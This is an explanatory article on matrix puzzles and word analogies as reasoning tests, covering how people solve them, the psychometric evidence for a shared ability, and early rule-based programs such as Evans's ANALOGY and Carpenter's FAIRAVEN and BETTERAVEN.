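# Visual analogy puzzles and word analogies as tests of machine reasoning

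## What the two kinds of test ask of a solver

Matrix puzzles and word analogies are short problems that psychologists use to measure reasoning. A matrix puzzle is a grid of figures, usually three by three, with one cell missing. The solver works out the rules that the rows or columns follow and supplies the missing figure. A word analogy has the form A is to B as C is to D, and the solver finds the word or pair of words that completes it. Word analogies were central to intelligence research by the early twentieth century, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known matrix test, dates from 1938. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since built large collections of both and tested programs on them, but they disagree about what a program's score shows.

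Both tests depend on analogy, which its entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science essentially defines as sameness of relations between sets of things that may have nothing else in common. An easy word analogy is "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" A glove covers a hand, so the solver looks for something that covers a foot. Sock and shoe both fit, and test writers usually resolve such ambiguity by offering a few options of which only one fits.

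In some tests, the solver must choose the whole second pair. *The Persian adaptation of Baddeley's 3-min grammatical reasoning test* gives a sample item in which mason is to wall as one of four pairs: artist and easel, fisherman and trout, author and book, or sculptor and mallet. A solver could justify any of the four with the relation "works with", but "makes" fits only author and book. Much of the task is therefore finding a narrow enough relation.

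### A matrix puzzle, solved aloud

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Row 2 | one square | two triangles | three circles |
| Row 3 | one triangle | two circles | ? |

A solver can start by comparing neighbouring cells in the top row, which has one circle, two squares and three triangles. The number rises by one at each step, and each shape appears in one cell. The second row follows both rules, with one square, two triangles and three circles. The third row has one triangle and two circles, so the missing cell needs three squares. Reading down the third column gives the same answer.

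Number and shape are the attributes here, meaning the properties of a figure that a rule can govern. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, sorted the rules in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the version of the test for able adults, into five types. They call the number rule above a "quantitative pairwise progression" and the shape rule a "distribution of three values". The other three types hold a value constant along the row, add or subtract figures to make the third cell, or put two values in two of the three cells and leave the other without one.

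The shapes also fit a second rule. Throughout the grid, a square follows a circle, a triangle follows a square and a circle follows a triangle, so a solver could treat the shapes as a repeating cycle. Carpenter and colleagues noted the same ambiguity in Raven-style problems. An arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock can be described as either a set of three values or a steady rotation of 120 degrees. Both descriptions lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the solver used.

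Most tests print an answer set below the grid, with one correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors. An option with two squares and another with three circles would make good distractors for this puzzle, since each follows one rule and breaks the other.

### The steps common to both

In 1977 the American psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed a sequence of steps for solving four-term analogies: encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. The same steps apply to matrices with little change.

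| Step | Hand, glove, foot | The matrix above |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the terms | Recall what each word means | Note the number and shape in each cell |
| Infer the relation | A glove covers a hand | The number rises by one; each row has every shape once |
| Map it to the new case | Foot takes the place of hand | Row 3 takes the place of rows 1 and 2 |
| Apply it | Something that covers a foot | Three of the shape that row 3 lacks |
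| Choose an answer | Sock, and not toe | Three squares, and not two squares |

Other lists divide the process differently. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had three steps: taking in the terms, inferring the relation, and finding the term that fits it. *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* also has three for picture analogies, in which people perceive the images, compare them to find the relations, and map those relations onto the gap.

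For matrices, there is fairly direct evidence of how well such lists describe what people do. Carpenter and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 students as they talked through 34 Raven problems. The students looked back and forth between neighbouring cells and stated the rules one at a time, often several seconds apart. Strong and weak solvers alike broke each problem into small pieces and worked through them in turn.

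The order of the steps is less settled for four-term analogies. Sternberg's list puts the relation between A and B first. In another family of theories, the solver first lines up A with C (hand with foot), then brings in B. In *Eye Movements Reveal Optimal Strategies for Analogical Reasoning*, Vendetti, Starr and colleagues (2017) tracked the eyes of 28 students as they solved 40 analogies made of pictures of everyday objects. Of the 898 correct trials they could classify, 446 fitted the A-to-B order and 307 fitted the A-to-C order. In the other 145, the student seemed to start from C and look for things that go with it. The A-to-B order fitted only about half the trials, so solvers don't seem to follow it as a fixed procedure. Students who used it more often were more accurate (a correlation of .42), and those who more often started from C were less accurate (−.48). These correlations are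 suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the average student got 91% right.

Sternberg came to doubt that his steps were basic units of thought. Sternberg (2022), in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, recalls that better reasoners spent longer on encoding, which makes little sense if intelligence is just speed at each step. The constant in his equations, meant to absorb whatever the named steps did not explain, also correlated best with tests of fluid reasoning. It is safer to read the list as a description of the work a solver must do than as an account of the mechanism that does it. This is especially true for a computer program, which may do the work in an order or by a method that no person would use.

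### Figures to see, words to know

The two tests differ at the first step. The table of circles and squares above describes each cell in words, which is part of the solver's job. A person looking at a printed grid does this almost without noticing. Carpenter and colleagues left this step out of their computer models, which worked from hand-coded descriptions of the cells. They argued that the omission was justified because their students had no trouble seeing squares and lines.

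Their students did have trouble deciding which figures go together. If one cell contains a shaded square and the next contains a shaded triangle and a plain square, a solver has to decide whether the squares correspond or the shaded figures do, and a solver who guesses wrong won't find the rule. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, tested 115 children aged 6 to 10 on small matrices with three features per cell. The children did better when the researchers split each puzzle into three one-feature puzzles. In an earlier experiment with adults, on which theirs builds, the same split removed most of the errors that low scorers made. So some of what looks like weak reasoning on a matrix may be difficulty separating the picture into its parts.

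Researchers can also remove the visual part of the task by writing the grid as digits or symbols. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses both pictures and text to test language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its 140 picture items come from RAVEN, a computer-generated dataset named after the older test, and its 200 text items are strings of symbols. It is debatable whether the text version requires the same reasoning as the picture version.

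A word analogy requires no such seeing, but the solver has to know the words. Holyoak (2004), in *Analogy*, notes that items with difficult vocabulary draw on learned knowledge as well as reasoning, and Sternberg remarks that a test of "verbal reasoning" can turn out to be mostly a vocabulary test. Ikuta and Miwa (2025), in *Analogical reasoning in first and second languages*, gave Japanese students 100 word analogies, such as skeleton is to bone as tornado is to wind, in Japanese and in English. The students were slower and less accurate in English, even though the researchers had removed rare words, replacing "cantaloupe" with "melon," for example. The relations were the same in both languages, so the gap came from something other than skill with relations, perhaps missing knowledge or the effort of reading a foreign language.

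The two kinds of test also get harder in different ways. A matrix gets harder as the number of rules a solver has to find and keep in mind increases. Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of rules, excluding those that hold a value constant, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Koch, Spinath and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank*, found a correlation of .53 between the number of rules and difficulty across their 220 new puzzles. A word analogy usually has a single relation to find, and writers make it harder by using rarer words or by choosing two pairs that are further from each other in meaning. For example, "blindness is to sight as poverty is to money" takes longer to solve than "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing".

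### What a score is supposed to measure

Psychologists give people these puzzles to measure something more general than skill at puzzles. They usually take this to be fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced this term and its counterpart, crystallized intelligence, which is the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. Matrix puzzles use plain geometric shapes so that learned knowledge matters as little as possible. A broader possibility is that the puzzles measure the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among people's scores on different mental tests.

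Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lack it even when every answer is correct. A solver given a set of answers may skip the rules and eliminate options that look wrong, so Koch and colleagues had people build the missing figure from 20 parts instead. Such tactics can change what a test measures. In a study of 425 Navy recruits by Larson, Alderton and Kaupp, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, low scorers' Raven results had almost no correlation (.08) with a broad battery of aptitude tests. The correlation rose to .43 when the researchers presented the same kind of puzzles in a training programme that discouraged these tactics.

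A shortcut is a regularity in the test material that lets a solver find the right answer without the intended reasoning. In the glove example, a solver could ignore hand and glove and pick the option that goes best with foot. This works if the options are sock, spoon, cloud and ladder. Good test writers therefore add an option such as toe, and people do sometimes choose such options. In the experiment by Vendetti and colleagues, about 64% of the errors were choices of a picture that was associated with the C term but had the wrong relation to it.

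Machines have more ways to succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to their ability to reason by analogy. Researchers often test them zero-shot, meaning without training on the task or worked examples of it, but a language model may still have seen the same analogy, or a very similar one, in its training text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can attempt a matrix in its printed form, but it can also get the answer wrong because it miscounted the triangles.

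It is hard to tell from a machine's success on one of the two tests whether it has the ability the other targets. There is some basis for this inference in people, since those who do well on one test tend to do well on the other (the test with the mason and the wall had a correlation of .53 with a short form of Raven's). But people all learn words and see shapes, and the link is not guaranteed to hold for a system with a vast vocabulary and poor sight, or the reverse. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises a related problem about matrices in text form. Even when a model picks the right completion, researchers must still work out how its performance maps onto human reasoning. The paper describes checking a model's predictions against human behaviour, which can include mistakes as well as successes.

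Even for people, neither test fully substitutes for the other. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites psychologists who hold that a sound measure of fluid intelligence needs verbal and numerical material as well as figures, and who warn against estimating *g* from Raven's alone. The underlying dispute is over whether analogy is one general ability or a set of processes that differ by subject matter, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as unresolved. If it is one ability, a machine that solves word analogies by reasoning about relations should be able to solve matrices once it can see them. If different processes handle different material, a machine could have one and lack another, and its score on the first test would not reveal what it lacked.

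## How psychologists came to see one ability behind both tests, 1920s to today

The idea that one ability lies behind both tests is older than the matrix puzzle. Charles Spearman had noticed that scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively, so people who do well on one tend to do better than average on the other. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with a general factor, *g*, which contributes to every test, plus a factor specific to each. He never defined *g* precisely, but by 1927 he had tied it to the "eduction of relations", his term for inferring how two things are related. On this account, someone who works out that a glove covers a hand is using *g* in a fairly pure form.

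A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Shreeves, Gugerty and Moore (2020), in *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, fitted a single factor to three scores from 105 American students and got loadings of .58 for a word analogy test, .76 for a paper-folding test of spatial skill and .64 for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The model implies a correlation of about .44 (.58 × .76) between word analogies and paper folding. Almost any three positively correlated tests can be fitted with a single factor, so the loadings show how closely the scores go together but not whether a single ability is the reason.

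### Raven's test and its place among the others

John Raven was Spearman's student, but his private notes, which his son lent to Carpenter and colleagues, suggest that he did not design his 1938 test to measure *g* alone. He wanted a series of overlapping sets of problems, each uniform in kind, that would call on different abilities. He wrote problems around six characteristics and ranked their difficulty by intuition and clinical experience, but he did not specify the mental processes needed to solve them.

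Later editions moved further from Raven's plan. In 1964 Forbes published error rates on the advanced test for 2,256 British adults, including applicants for telephone engineering jobs, trainee teachers and air force recruits. The test's editors used these figures to choose which problems to keep and to order them by difficulty, without regard to any theory of how people solve them. Carpenter and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of Raven's implicit theory and statistical selection.

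In the year Raven's test appeared, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone published a rival account, in which intelligence consists of many separate abilities, some quite specific to words, numbers or space. The two camps disagreed about how much the word "intelligence" should cover, but they could agree on which tests correlated with each other. In the 1980s, researchers used those correlations to map the tests.

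The method plots each test as a point on a plane, placing tests closer together the more strongly they correlate. Marshalek, Lohman and Snow (1983), in *The complexity continuum in the radex and hierarchical models of intelligence*, applied it to tests that 241 high-school students had taken. Raven's test landed near the centre, along with others that demand a lot of reasoning, such as completing a series of letters. Simple tests lay towards the edge, in separate sectors for words, numbers, and pictures and shapes. The tests at the centre correlated highly with one another, although some used words and some used figures.

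In 1984, Snow, Kyllonen and Marshalek published an idealised map summarising several sets of data. Raven's test is at the centre, with analogies made of words, numbers and geometric figures close around it. The map did much to establish the idea that matrix puzzles and analogies of every kind draw on the same ability. Marshalek and colleagues suggested that this might be the ability to assemble a strategy, monitor how it is going and change it where necessary, which they thought complex tasks require whatever their material.

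The maps contain no information beyond the correlations that went into them. Marshalek and colleagues showed that the closer a test is to the centre, the more strongly it correlates with the general factor, so calling Raven's test central means that it correlates well with the other tests. Carpenter and colleagues argued that a theory of how people solve Raven's test should also explain much of the reasoning in neighbouring tests. That may be right, but closeness on the map only means that the same people tend to score well on both tests, and they could be using different methods on each.

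Test publishers have nonetheless built the idea of one shared ability into their products. The German Intelligence Structure Test, which *Which Cognitive Abilities Make the Difference* describes, measures reasoning with nine sets of 20 questions, three each for words, numbers and figures. One of the verbal sets uses word analogies ("forest is to tree as meadow is to what?"), and one of the figural sets uses matrices. *Validation of the Short Parallel and Extra-Short Form*, which covers a newer matrix test from Heidelberg, states that figural matrices can count as the best single indicators of general intelligence.

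Cattell was less sure about using only one kind of item. He wanted a good measure to contain several subtests, so that the peculiarities of each would average out. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, likewise wrote that some of the variance in scores on Raven's test is specific to that test because it contains only matrices. Both men still accepted that matrices measure the general ability to a considerable degree.

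### The size of the correlations

People who argue that the tests measure one ability often cite two correlations. Tabatabaee-Yazdi, who built the word analogy test with the mason and the wall for research on second-language learning, reported a correlation of .53 between it and a short form of Raven's advanced test. *The Persian adaptation of Baddeley's 3-min grammatical reasoning test* repeats this figure without giving the sample. *The Unique Contributions of Verbal Analogical Reasoning and Nonverbal Matrix Reasoning* (Brookman‐Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar correlation of .52 among 36 English pupils aged 11 to 15 who took both kinds of test. With so few pupils, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about .2 to .7.

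The other number is .72, the correlation between the SAT and Raven's advanced test that Shreeves and colleagues cite from Frey and Detterman (2004). Frey and Detterman observed a correlation of .48 among 104 undergraduates. They adjusted it upward to .72 to estimate the correlation in a broader population, because university admissions exclude most low scorers and a narrow range of scores shrinks a correlation.

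The SAT also covers much more than analogies, including reading and mathematics, and researchers disagree about which kind of intelligence it mostly reflects. Shreeves and colleagues used it as a measure of fluid intelligence. Engle, Tuholski and colleagues (1999), in *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence*, thought it mixes fluid and crystallized ability, and they used it as their best estimate of crystallized ability. So the .72 is weak evidence about word analogies in particular.

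These values can be compared with those for other pairs of tests. Broadway and Engle (2010) gave 88 adults a set of 12 Raven problems and a test of continuing series of letters, numbers or words, and the scores correlated .62. Cattell's own test, which includes some matrices among its four parts, correlated .57 with Raven's in an earlier study by Conway and colleagues.

| Tests | Correlation | People tested |
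|---|---|---|
| Word analogies and Wechsler matrices (Brookman‐Byrne and colleagues) | .52 | 36 pupils aged 11 to 15 |
| Letter, number and word series and 12 Raven problems (Broadway and Engle) | .62 | 88 adults |
| SAT and Raven's advanced test (Frey and Detterman) | .48 observed, .72 after correction | 104 undergraduates |
| Word analogies and sentences about a square and a circle (*The Persian adaptation*) | .50 | 46 Iranian students |
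| Short Raven test and the same sentences (*The Persian adaptation*) | .35 | 52 Iranian students |
| Memory for letters while judging sentences, and 12 Raven problems (Broadway and Engle) | .47 | 88 adults |

A correlation of about .5 is large by the standards of psychology. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one test that goes along with variation in the other, which for .53 is 28%. Some of the remaining 72% is noise, because a person who took either test twice would not get the same score both times. To correct for this, Spearman divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means a test free of noise. In the Persian study, the short Raven test had a reliability of .71 and the word analogies .77. If those values also held for Tabatabaee-Yazdi's sample, the corrected correlation would be about .7,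 which is strong but well short of the 1 expected if the tests measured exactly the same thing.

The memory task in the last row of the table makes it harder to read a correlation of .5 as a sign of shared reasoning about relations. In that task, people judged whether a sentence made sense, saw a letter to remember, and repeated this with more sentences and letters before reporting the letters in order. The task has no rule to discover, yet scores on it correlated .47 with Raven's problems, not far below the figures for word analogies.

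Many psychologists take this as a clue to what the general ability is. A hard matrix and the letter task might both strain working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something else with it. Engle and colleagues report a study by Kyllonen and Christal in which a working-memory factor and a reasoning factor correlated between .80 and .90. Each factor pools several tests, which removes much of the noise. O'Brien and colleagues list two other candidates, the speed at which people process information and the ability to break a problem into manageable parts. These explanations have different implications for word analogies, which usually have only one relation to find and place little demand on memory.

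### Where the scores come apart

Two tests can have much in common and still differ in important ways. The pupils in the study by Brookman-Byrne and colleagues also lay in a brain scanner and judged whether 96 statements about school science and maths were true or false. The researchers had expected word analogies to matter more for science, which depends on language, and matrices to matter more for maths, which they considered more visual.

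Only the prediction about science held up. Accuracy in science correlated .69 with word analogies and .35 with matrices. Word analogies again had the higher correlation in maths, at .50 against .23. Even with only 36 pupils, a gap as wide as the one in science would seldom arise by chance, but the one in maths could have.

Vocabulary is an obvious explanation, because pupils who knew more words did better on the analogies (a correlation of .51) but hardly any better on the matrices (.20, which is within the range of chance for this sample). Brookman-Byrne and colleagues therefore checked how much the reasoning tests added after controlling for vocabulary and other skills. For science, vocabulary accounted for about 42% of the differences in accuracy and a verbal memory task for another 11%. Word analogies then added 12%, and matrices added nothing further. For maths, neither reasoning test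 added anything. So the analogy test seems to have measured something relevant to science, beyond vocabulary, that the matrix test did not measure or measured less well. But the pupils had to read the science statements, which would give any verbal test some advantage.

In 1995, DeShon and colleagues proposed that Raven's advanced matrix problems fall into two sets. Visuospatial problems mostly require manipulating the figures visually, for instance by laying one on top of another, and putting one's thoughts into words interferes with solving them. Verbal-analytic problems require logical operations on categories, such as noticing that each row contains one of each shape. If this is right, some matrices might be closer to word analogies than to other matrices.

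Chen, De Beuckelaer and colleagues (2017), in *Distinct neural substrates of visuospatial and verbal-analytic reasoning*, looked for this division in the brain. They gave Raven's advanced test to 260 people and scanned them at rest, so that the scans would not simply reflect how hard each problem was. For each small region, they calculated how closely its activity followed that of the rest of the brain. People who did better on the 13 visuospatial problems tended to have less connected visual areas at the back of the brain and a more connected region in the left temporal lobe. Those who did better on the 12 verbal-analytic problems tended to have more connected angular gyri, which help integrate information from different senses, and a less connected region in the right frontal lobe. The individual correlations were modest, at most .29.

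The case for two kinds of reasoning depends on the brain data, because the scores support it much more weakly. The two sets of problems correlated only .43, which Chen and colleagues point out leaves 82% of the variation in each set unexplained by the other. But the sets' reliabilities were only .35 and .48, and Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the correlation to 1.05. A correlation can't exceed 1, so noise alone could explain why the observed one fell short of it. Reliability estimates tend to be too low for short sets of dissimilar problems, so the exact corrected value should not be taken seriously. Still, these scores can't show that the problems measure two abilities rather than one.

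In an earlier imaging study, Prabhakaran and colleagues (1997) scanned people while they solved Raven problems. Visuospatial and verbal-analytic problems both activated regions that support working memory, and the verbal-analytic problems also activated areas in the left frontal lobe. But the verbal-analytic problems are harder and take longer. Chen's participants got 62% of them right, compared with 81% of the visuospatial ones. The extra activity might reflect extra effort, so Chen and colleagues preferred to scan people at rest.

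### What happens to matrices when language is lost

Brain damage allows a more direct test, because it can remove an ability that every healthy adult has. Aphasia is a loss of language after a brain injury, most often a stroke in the left half of the brain. If solving matrices were purely visual, people with aphasia should do it as well as other stroke patients.

Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, reviews a long series of Italian studies in which De Renzi and coworkers gave patients the Coloured Progressive Matrices, an easier version of Raven's test, along with other tasks that need no speech. People with aphasia did poorly on the matrices and on sorting objects by abstract categories. Patients with damage to the right half of the brain instead had trouble with demanding perceptual tasks, such as picking out overlapping figures.

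The American psychologist Juliana Baldo and her coworkers looked more closely at which matrices are difficult for people with aphasia. Some of Raven's easier items show a continuous pattern with a piece missing, like wallpaper with a hole in it, and a solver can find the right piece by extending the lines. Others require the solver to compare figures and work out a relation. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in this earlier work, people with aphasia did worse than other stroke patients mainly on the relational items.

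The 2015 study compared two other picture tests in 60 people who had a stroke in the left half of the brain, 37 of whom had aphasia. In Picture Arrangement, a person puts drawings in order so that they tell a story. People with aphasia scored 35% on average, and those without it scored 61%. In Picture Completion, which needs less reasoning, a person points to what is missing from a drawing. The averages on this test were 49% and 69%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury. Scores on Picture Arrangement rose with patients' ability to understand and repeat speech, but not with their ability to name objects or speak fluently.

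Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves through hard problems. They also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that went untreated until she was 32 and then acquired only limited language. She did well on several visuospatial tasks but badly on Raven's matrices and Picture Arrangement.

There are reasons for caution about that conclusion. The people with aphasia had lost about four times as much brain tissue as the others (136 cubic centimetres against 32), and a statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for a difference of that size. By the test's own norms, 13.5% of them were significantly impaired on Picture Arrangement and 18.9% on Picture Completion, the reverse of what would be expected if the loss were specific to reasoning. People who grow up without language probably also miss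 most of what schools teach.

Even if the conclusion is right, it links the two kinds of test more than it separates them, because solving a matrix without words would take the same ability as solving a word analogy, at least when the puzzle requires comparing relations.

Reports of people who lose language and still reason well point the other way. Baldo and colleagues mention a study of two people with aphasia in which only one did poorly on Picture Arrangement, and that person may have had trouble seeing the pictures. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three people who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems whose answer depends on the order of the numbers. Neither study used matrices. If even one person loses language but keeps a kind of reasoning, that reasoning can go on without intact language, whereas an average deficit in a group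 might come from damage to neighbouring tissue. A person with severe aphasia who could solve hard matrices would necessarily fail a word analogy test, and so would have one skill without the other.

### Schooling and culture

Evidence suggests that culture affects scores on matrix puzzles, although the puzzles contain no words and many psychologists long treated them as nearly free of culture. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that young Dutch men who took a Raven test for the army in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those who had taken it in 1952. Genes do not change that quickly, so something in how people grew up, learned or approached such puzzles must have changed.

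Scores on Raven's test also correlate with school grades. Laidra, Pullmann and Allik, whose results the Persian study summarises, found correlations between .32 and .54 in pupils aged 7 to 19, lower in the later school years. It is hard to settle which influences the other. HMH's *Cognitively Speaking* (2005), a newsletter from the publisher of a school ability test, describes an old disagreement about why tests of ability and tests of achievement overlap. Spearman and Jensen took the overlap to be mostly ability showing up in schoolwork, while others, among them the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, took it to be mostly the product of learning. The newsletter also describes a popular compromise that ranks tasks from familiar ones, which resemble achievement tests, to novel ones, which resemble ability tests.

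The dispute is relevant to the link between matrices and word analogies because schooling might raise scores on both, by teaching words and by teaching the habit of looking for a rule in unfamiliar material.

### From a correlation to an ability

Here are invented scores for six people on a matrix test and a word analogy test, each with 20 questions.

| Person | Matrices | Word analogies |
|---|---|---|
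| Ann | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 |
| Cal | 10 | 6 |
| Dee | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 14 | 14 |
| Fay | 16 | 12 |

The correlation is .54, about the same as in the real studies, and the average on each test is 11. If a seventh person from the same town took only the word analogies and scored 16, a sensible guess for their matrices score would be 11 plus .54 times 5, or a little under 14. The guess might be well off for one person, but over many people such guesses would be more accurate than assuming that everyone scores 11. The correlation justifies this kind of prediction, and employers and schools that use such tests rely on it.

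The correlation is much weaker evidence about why the scores go together. Dee, Eve and Fay may have more of a general ability to reason about relations. Or they may have stayed at school longer, which added six points to each of their scores on both tests. Without those six points, their matrix scores would be 6, 8 and 10 and their analogy scores 10, 8 and 6, the same as those of Ann, Ben and Cal. Within each group of three, whoever is best at matrices is worst at analogies, so under the second explanation the two skills are perfectly opposed and schooling produces the entire positive correlation. The six pairs of scores fit both explanations. To decide between them, a researcher would have to measure schooling, or change it, and see what happened to the scores.

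Real data are never as tidy as this invented case, and few psychologists would attribute all the positive correlations among mental tests to schooling. The case shows only that scores on two tests can correlate across people even when the tests have no requirements in common. Shared genes, health or motivation could also produce such a correlation.

Now suppose a computer program takes the tests. It has learned the relations among words from a huge amount of text and cannot interpret pictures. It gets 18 on the word analogies but only 2 on the matrices, which is about what it would get there by guessing among eight options per question. The formula that worked for the townspeople predicts a matrix score of almost 15. Adding the program to the table lowers the correlation from .54 to −.13. The original correlation still holds for the six townspeople, but they all had eyes, had learned to speak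 and had gone to school for some time, and the program shares none of that history.

The same caution applies when a program does well on both tests, because it might have two separate skills. It also applies when researchers use the human correlation to interpret a language model's scores, as some did with GPT-3 in the early 2020s. How well a score on one test supports conclusions about the other depends on why the scores correlate in people and whether that reason also applies to the program. If the correlation in people comes mainly from limits on working memory, for example, the reason will not apply to a program that can store all eight cells of a matrix exactly and reread them as often as needed.

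## Programs with hand-written rules, 1960s to 1990s and after

The first programs to attempt such tests lacked the shared upbringing that might explain why people's scores correlate. Programmers wrote out every step, so a reader could see how a program reached its answer and how much of the work a person had done beforehand.

### Evans's ANALOGY

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, a program that answered questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Evans took most of the questions from American college entrance tests. They are laid out like word analogies but use figures, as matrix puzzles do.

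In his main example, figure A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In figure B the dot has gone and the rectangle stands to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a Z inside a larger shape, again with a dot above. ANALOGY worked through the problem like this:

1. It split each figure into parts. Figure A gave a dot, a rectangle and a triangle.
2. It worked out relations among the parts, such as "the rectangle is inside the triangle". To test for "inside", it ran a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the picture and counted how often the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant inside.
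3. It compared parts across figures, looking for a rotation, reflection or change of size that turned one into the other. The rectangle and triangle turned up again in B, and the dot didn't.
4. It wrote a rule for getting from A to B: remove the dot, and move the inner part from inside the outer part to its left.
5. It tried the rule on C and each of the five options, and deleted whatever details did not hold in both cases.
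6. It chose the option whose rule had lost the least.

The program eliminated two options at step 5 because the wrong number of parts disappeared. It chose the option with the Z to the left of the larger shape. The only statements removed from that option's rule were those identifying the two remaining parts as a rectangle and a triangle, details a person would want to ignore.

The answer options affected which rule ANALOGY used. In another problem, it picked a large circle by a rule that removed the inner object. When Evans replaced the circle with a large square, the program picked the square by a different rule, which removed the outer object and enlarged the inner one.

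Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions on such a test. The median score of college-preparatory pupils rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Evans had not yet given the program a complete test, so the comparison is rough.

Evans typed in each figure by hand as a list of coordinates and curvatures, so that a triangle became three corners joined by lines of zero curvature. He thought a simple line-tracing program could produce the same lists from a scanned image. He also chose the relations that ANALOGY could notice, the transformations it could try and the formula that scored the rules. But he did not tell it that the rectangle was inside the triangle, or that this relation mattered.

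The half of the program that found rules treated relations such as INSIDE and LEFT as labels and made no use of their meanings. Nothing in that half was specific to pictures, although Evans used it only on them.

### Bongard's two sets of pictures

In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published 100 visual puzzles of another kind in an appendix to a book on pattern recognition. Each has twelve pictures, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what distinguishes the two sets. In a simple made-up example, every picture on the left has a small figure inside a larger one, and every picture on the right has the small figure outside. The shapes, sizes and shading vary from picture to picture but don't affect the answer.

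The answer is a phrase that separates the two sets of pictures, so the solver cannot work backwards from a list of options as ANALOGY did. No figure changes into another, and no cell is missing. Several phrases may be true, and the solver has to guess which idea the designer meant. For example, if the pictures on the left also contained fewer lines than those on the right, "few lines" would separate the sets as well as "inside".

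Bongard offered the problems as a challenge for machine vision. They became widely known through *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that the skill of solving them lies close to the core of pure intelligence. The problems are awkward for a program like ANALOGY because, although a programmer can easily add "inside" to its list of relations, the next problem may depend on something that is not on the list.

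### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Raven's test is more regular. Carpenter and colleagues found five types of rule that cover nearly all the advanced problems they examined, though some types are harder than others. Researchers later used these types to generate matrix puzzles by computer.

| Rule type | Example of a row | Errors by 12 students |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative pairwise progression | one square, two squares, three squares | 6% |
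| Figure addition or subtraction | a vertical line, a horizontal line, a cross | 17% |
| Distribution of three values | a circle, a square and a triangle, in any order | 29% |
| Distribution of two values | a line, a line, nothing | 56%, in problems with three or four such rules |
| Constant in a row | three dark figures | almost no effect when added to another rule |

A solver can find a progression by comparing only two neighbouring cells, but must consider all three cells together to add figures or notice that each shape appears once. Students who got stuck on these problems often kept looking for one change that would turn each cell into the next.

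Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs to test their account of how people solve the problems. FAIRAVEN consists of 121 if-then instructions, each carried out when its conditions hold in the program's working memory. It compares neighbouring cells in the top row and checks whether the pattern of similarities and differences fits one of its built-in rule types. It does the same for the second row, restates the rules in general form, and uses them to build the missing figure. It searches the answer set only after building the figure. It solved 23 of 34 problems, which was the median score of the 12 students.

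BETTERAVEN solved 32 problems, about as many as the best student. Unlike FAIRAVEN, it can pair a figure with an empty space, which allows it to use the rule about two values. The other main difference is its goal monitor, a set of 15 instructions that records the program's goals, makes it look for one rule at a time, and backs up when a guess fails. FAIRAVEN would try to confirm three or four rules at once and lose track of them.

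Carpenter and colleagues concluded that good solvers differ from average ones mainly in forming more abstract rules and keeping track of more goals. To test the role of goals, they altered BETTERAVEN so that the rules it had found pushed goals out of memory. It solved four fewer problems with room for five rules, eight fewer with room for four, and eleven fewer with room for three.

They also gave 45 students Raven's test and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught everyone a method beforehand, so the students had little to discover, but they had to remember a chain of subgoals because moving any disc requires first moving every disc above it. Errors on the two tasks correlated at .77 across all the students and at .57 among the 34 with the highest Raven scores.

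The comparison of the two programs is weaker evidence about goals than it looks. When the researchers removed only the rule about two values from BETTERAVEN, it solved nine fewer problems and fell to FAIRAVEN's level, so missing knowledge of one rule could account for the whole gap. Carpenter and colleagues respond that each of those nine problems also contains several rules and so strains memory too. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence because solving that puzzle doesn't require knowing such a rule. However, the result is a correlation across people, so its cause is uncertain, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the puzzle also requires some abstraction.

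Unlike a person, BETTERAVEN ran short of memory only when its designers limited it. It also took about 23 processing cycles to find each new rule, whether a problem had two rules or three, whereas the students took roughly 10 seconds per rule on two-rule problems and 24 seconds per rule on three-rule problems.

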